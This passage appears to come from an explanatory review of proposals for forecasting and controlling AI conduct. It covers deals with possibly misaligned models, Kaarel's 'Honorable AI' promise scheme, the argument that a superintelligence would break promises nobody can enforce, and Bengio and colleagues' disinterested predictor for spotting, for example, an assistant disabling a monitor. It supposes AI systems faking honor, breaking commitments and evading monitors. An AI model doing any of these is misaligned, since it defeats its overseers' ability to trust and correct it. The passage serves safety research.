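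The main benefit is that openly acknowledging a conflict makes a deal possible. If both sides know what the model wants, developers can offer it some of that in exchange for cooperation. Pan adds that some people would see telling the model as the cooperative thing to do. Others might think that safety based on the model's ignorance is too fragile to be worth preserving. This argument is stronger the more likely the model is to discover the truth anyway, since developers would then face the first drawback without having prepared for it.

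None of this works unless the model believes them. *Being honest with AIs* points out that developers routinely test models on invented scenarios, so it is reasonable for a model to distrust what they say. It proposes that they adopt a principled policy about when to be honest with AIs, and keep to it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the policy could matter. Suppose a model thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is misaligned. Its developers always tell misaligned models the truth, but they also tell a fraction t of aligned models that they are misaligned, as a test. On hearing the news, the model should believe it with probability

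0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95t).

If t is 20 percent, that is only 21 percent. If t is 1 percent, it is 84 percent.

Telling the model might also make it behave worse. Training on documents about misaligned AIs had that effect in one test by Tice and colleagues, though a single message in a prompt may have a different effect from documents in pretraining. Developers would still have to test the informed model again, because they ran their earlier tests on the uninformed one.

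### Promising instead of predicting

If a person predicts that she will visit a friend in hospital and then doesn't go, she was simply wrong. A promise would have given her a reason to go that she might not otherwise have had, and promises are useful because they can change what happens in this way. A forecast can be accurate even if the forecaster has no control over what happens.

*Honorable AI*, a forum essay by Kaarel, proposes relying on this difference. Humans would find or create an AI of roughly human ability that keeps its word even in extreme circumstances. They would ask it to prevent anyone from building other human-level AIs for 1,000 years, while disturbing human life as little as possible, and offer it half the universe in return. If it promised, they would release it and let it become more capable.

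The AI must be honest and able to make commitments. Honesty here also rules out deliberately confusing itself so that it can say something false without lying. Making a commitment means changing itself into an agent that will do what it promises, and knowing whether the change succeeded. Such an AI can only give a truthful "yes" or "no". If it prefers the deal to no deal, it makes the commitment, says "yes" and later does its best to keep its word.

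A promise still contains a self-forecast, because the AI has to judge whether its commitment will last, but the AI can work on making the forecast true before giving it. An honest agent that can't do this may have to refuse to promise. Kaarel doubts that he could currently make such a promise himself, because he couldn't assign a high enough probability to keeping it. He thinks ten years of practice might be enough. He guesses that fewer than 100,000 people alive would be suitable, and perhaps fewer than 100.

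The changes that can make a forecast wrong can also lead an AI to break a promise. Kaarel expects that most people, if offered many ways to improve themselves quickly, would badly damage their values and their commitment to any promise they had made. The AI might also have to keep its word for what feels like millions of years, to beings unlike itself, with little outside punishment for breaking it. But he replies that the AI might not have to change much, since a very able human mind that ran 100 times faster and could copy itself would probably be powerful enough for the job. The promise could also limit how much the AI may improve itself before it finishes.

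The wording has to keep its meaning too. Kaarel considers asking the AI to destroy all computers, because "computer" is less open to interpretation than "AI". But he expects people would respond by inventing biological computers, and the AI would then have to decide whether those count. An ontological shift would raise many more such questions.

TsviBT, who debated the plan with Kaarel, doubts that a human-level agent could mean such a promise. He also thinks a wiser agent might rightly break one. Suppose someone has left a solar system to an AI that only wants to make paperclips. They might realize on reflection that they could take it back and that no reasonable agent would think less of them. Kaarel answers that a commitment can be more like taking over the family business, where people reshape what they care about and don't keep recalculating whether to stay. TsviBT sees this kind of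 commitment as partly a valuable human trait and partly a product of limited minds, and he wouldn't expect it between strangers whose aims conflict.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online book material, is more pessimistic. It argues that AIs probably won't value promise-keeping for its own sake, any more than they will share human curiosity, and that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word because nobody could punish it for a breach. The lack of punishment matters only if the AI doesn't value promise-keeping for its own sake. An AI that keeps promises only because they are useful has no reason to keep one that has stopped being useful. But if keeping its word is one of its final goals, then by the general argument for goal preservation, it has a reason to protect that goal as it becomes more capable.

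Finding the right AI might be the hardest part, because a dishonorable one would also say "yes". Kaarel's test is based on Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a driver will rescue a traveler from the desert only if the traveler will pay after reaching town, when the traveler no longer gains anything by paying. He imagines running many simulated societies that don't know about the outside world and reading what their members write about such cases. They would have no reason to fake honor for observers they didn't know about. He expects that directly training an AI to pass tests of integrity would mostly produce AIs that only look honorable.

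If h is the share of candidates that are honorable, t the share of these that pass the test and e the share of the others that pass, then a candidate that passes is honorable with probability

ht / (ht + (1 − h)e).

Kaarel guesses that at least one in ten billion human-level creatures produced by evolution would be suitable. If the true share is that low and every suitable candidate passes the test, 90 percent confidence that a passing candidate is suitable requires a test that wrongly passes no more than about one in 90 billion unsuitable ones. Developers would need either a test that strict or a far better source of candidates. According to a note on one copy of *Honorable AI*, the plan also seems to require some way to detect lies about the deal. A lie detector would help check whether the AI has made the commitment, which is a question about its present state, but it wouldn't show that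 the commitment will last.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Developers could also get the forecast from a separate system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that estimates probabilities without trying to bring anything about. It is "disinterested" because its training gives it no reason to prefer one outcome to another. The paper's argument is theoretical, and it specifies what some components must do without providing finished algorithms for them.

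The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Its developers never reward it for the effects of its answers or choose between versions based on what happened after deployment. The predictor can still forecast the consequences of its answers, but training doesn't favor answers that lead to particular consequences. An assistant trained for accurate self-forecasts lacks this protection, because it can improve its score by changing its behavior.

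The dataset also separates facts from claims. If an assistant says it would never use a forbidden tool, the dataset records as fact only that the assistant said so. The predictor has to estimate separately how likely the assistant is to use the tool, treating the statement as one piece of evidence among others. A denial that every model makes should carry no weight.

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from an initial set of beliefs P₀ and the data Dₙ. For a statement y in a context x, this is

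Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The predictor's answer can be wrong in two ways. Limited computing power may keep it from reaching Pₙ, and Pₙ may itself be wrong because of poor data or bad initial beliefs. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" for a predictor whose answers approximate Pₙ and serve no strategic purpose, so an honest predictor can still be mistaken.

Their main theorem is about danger rather than accuracy. To cause a serious and complicated harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the risk in many related answers, in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible predictors do this by accident. They group predictors by how well they fit the training target. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and let C limit how much training can increase that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most

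C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the limit would be one in a million, but the theorem doesn't supply these numbers. The case for a small R depends on the claim that harm requires coordination, and the case for a small C depends on the claim that training has no signal favoring harmful consequences. A critic could accept the mathematics and doubt either claim. For instance, training might favor some feature that dangerous predictors happen to share.

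Bengio and colleagues also leave out harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which are the mistakes that matter most for forecasting. They acknowledge that they only partly solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The predictor has to express its reasoning in statements whose probabilities it also estimates, but it might contain information that it can't put into words.

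Such a predictor could still forecast an assistant's conduct better than the assistant does. It would have no reason to favor the assistant, and it could use test records, the behavior of similar models and the contents of planned training data. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a much simpler system with some of this information far outperformed the self-forecasts. The dataset could also include measurements of the assistant's internal activity, even activity that the assistant can't report. The predictor would lack only the information that the assistant can get through introspection but nobody can measure.

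In the proposed design, a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated risk of harm too far. The guardrail also helps when announcing a forecast affects whether it comes true. Several forecasts might then each be accurate once announced, and the surrounding software chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect. An assistant that forecasts its own refusals makes the same kind of choice, but people can't see how it chooses.

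Developers would have to ask the predictor about conduct, such as whether an assistant will disable a monitor, because such questions have definite answers. There may be no definite answer to whether the assistant's values will be good, and Bengio and colleagues don't claim that their predictor would converge on moral truth. The predictor also couldn't work out every move of a much more capable system, as research on Vingean reflection explains, though it might still foresee what the system will achieve. Forecasts further ahead would be limited too, because the predictor can't give a definite answer about the effects of training that the developers haven't chosen yet.
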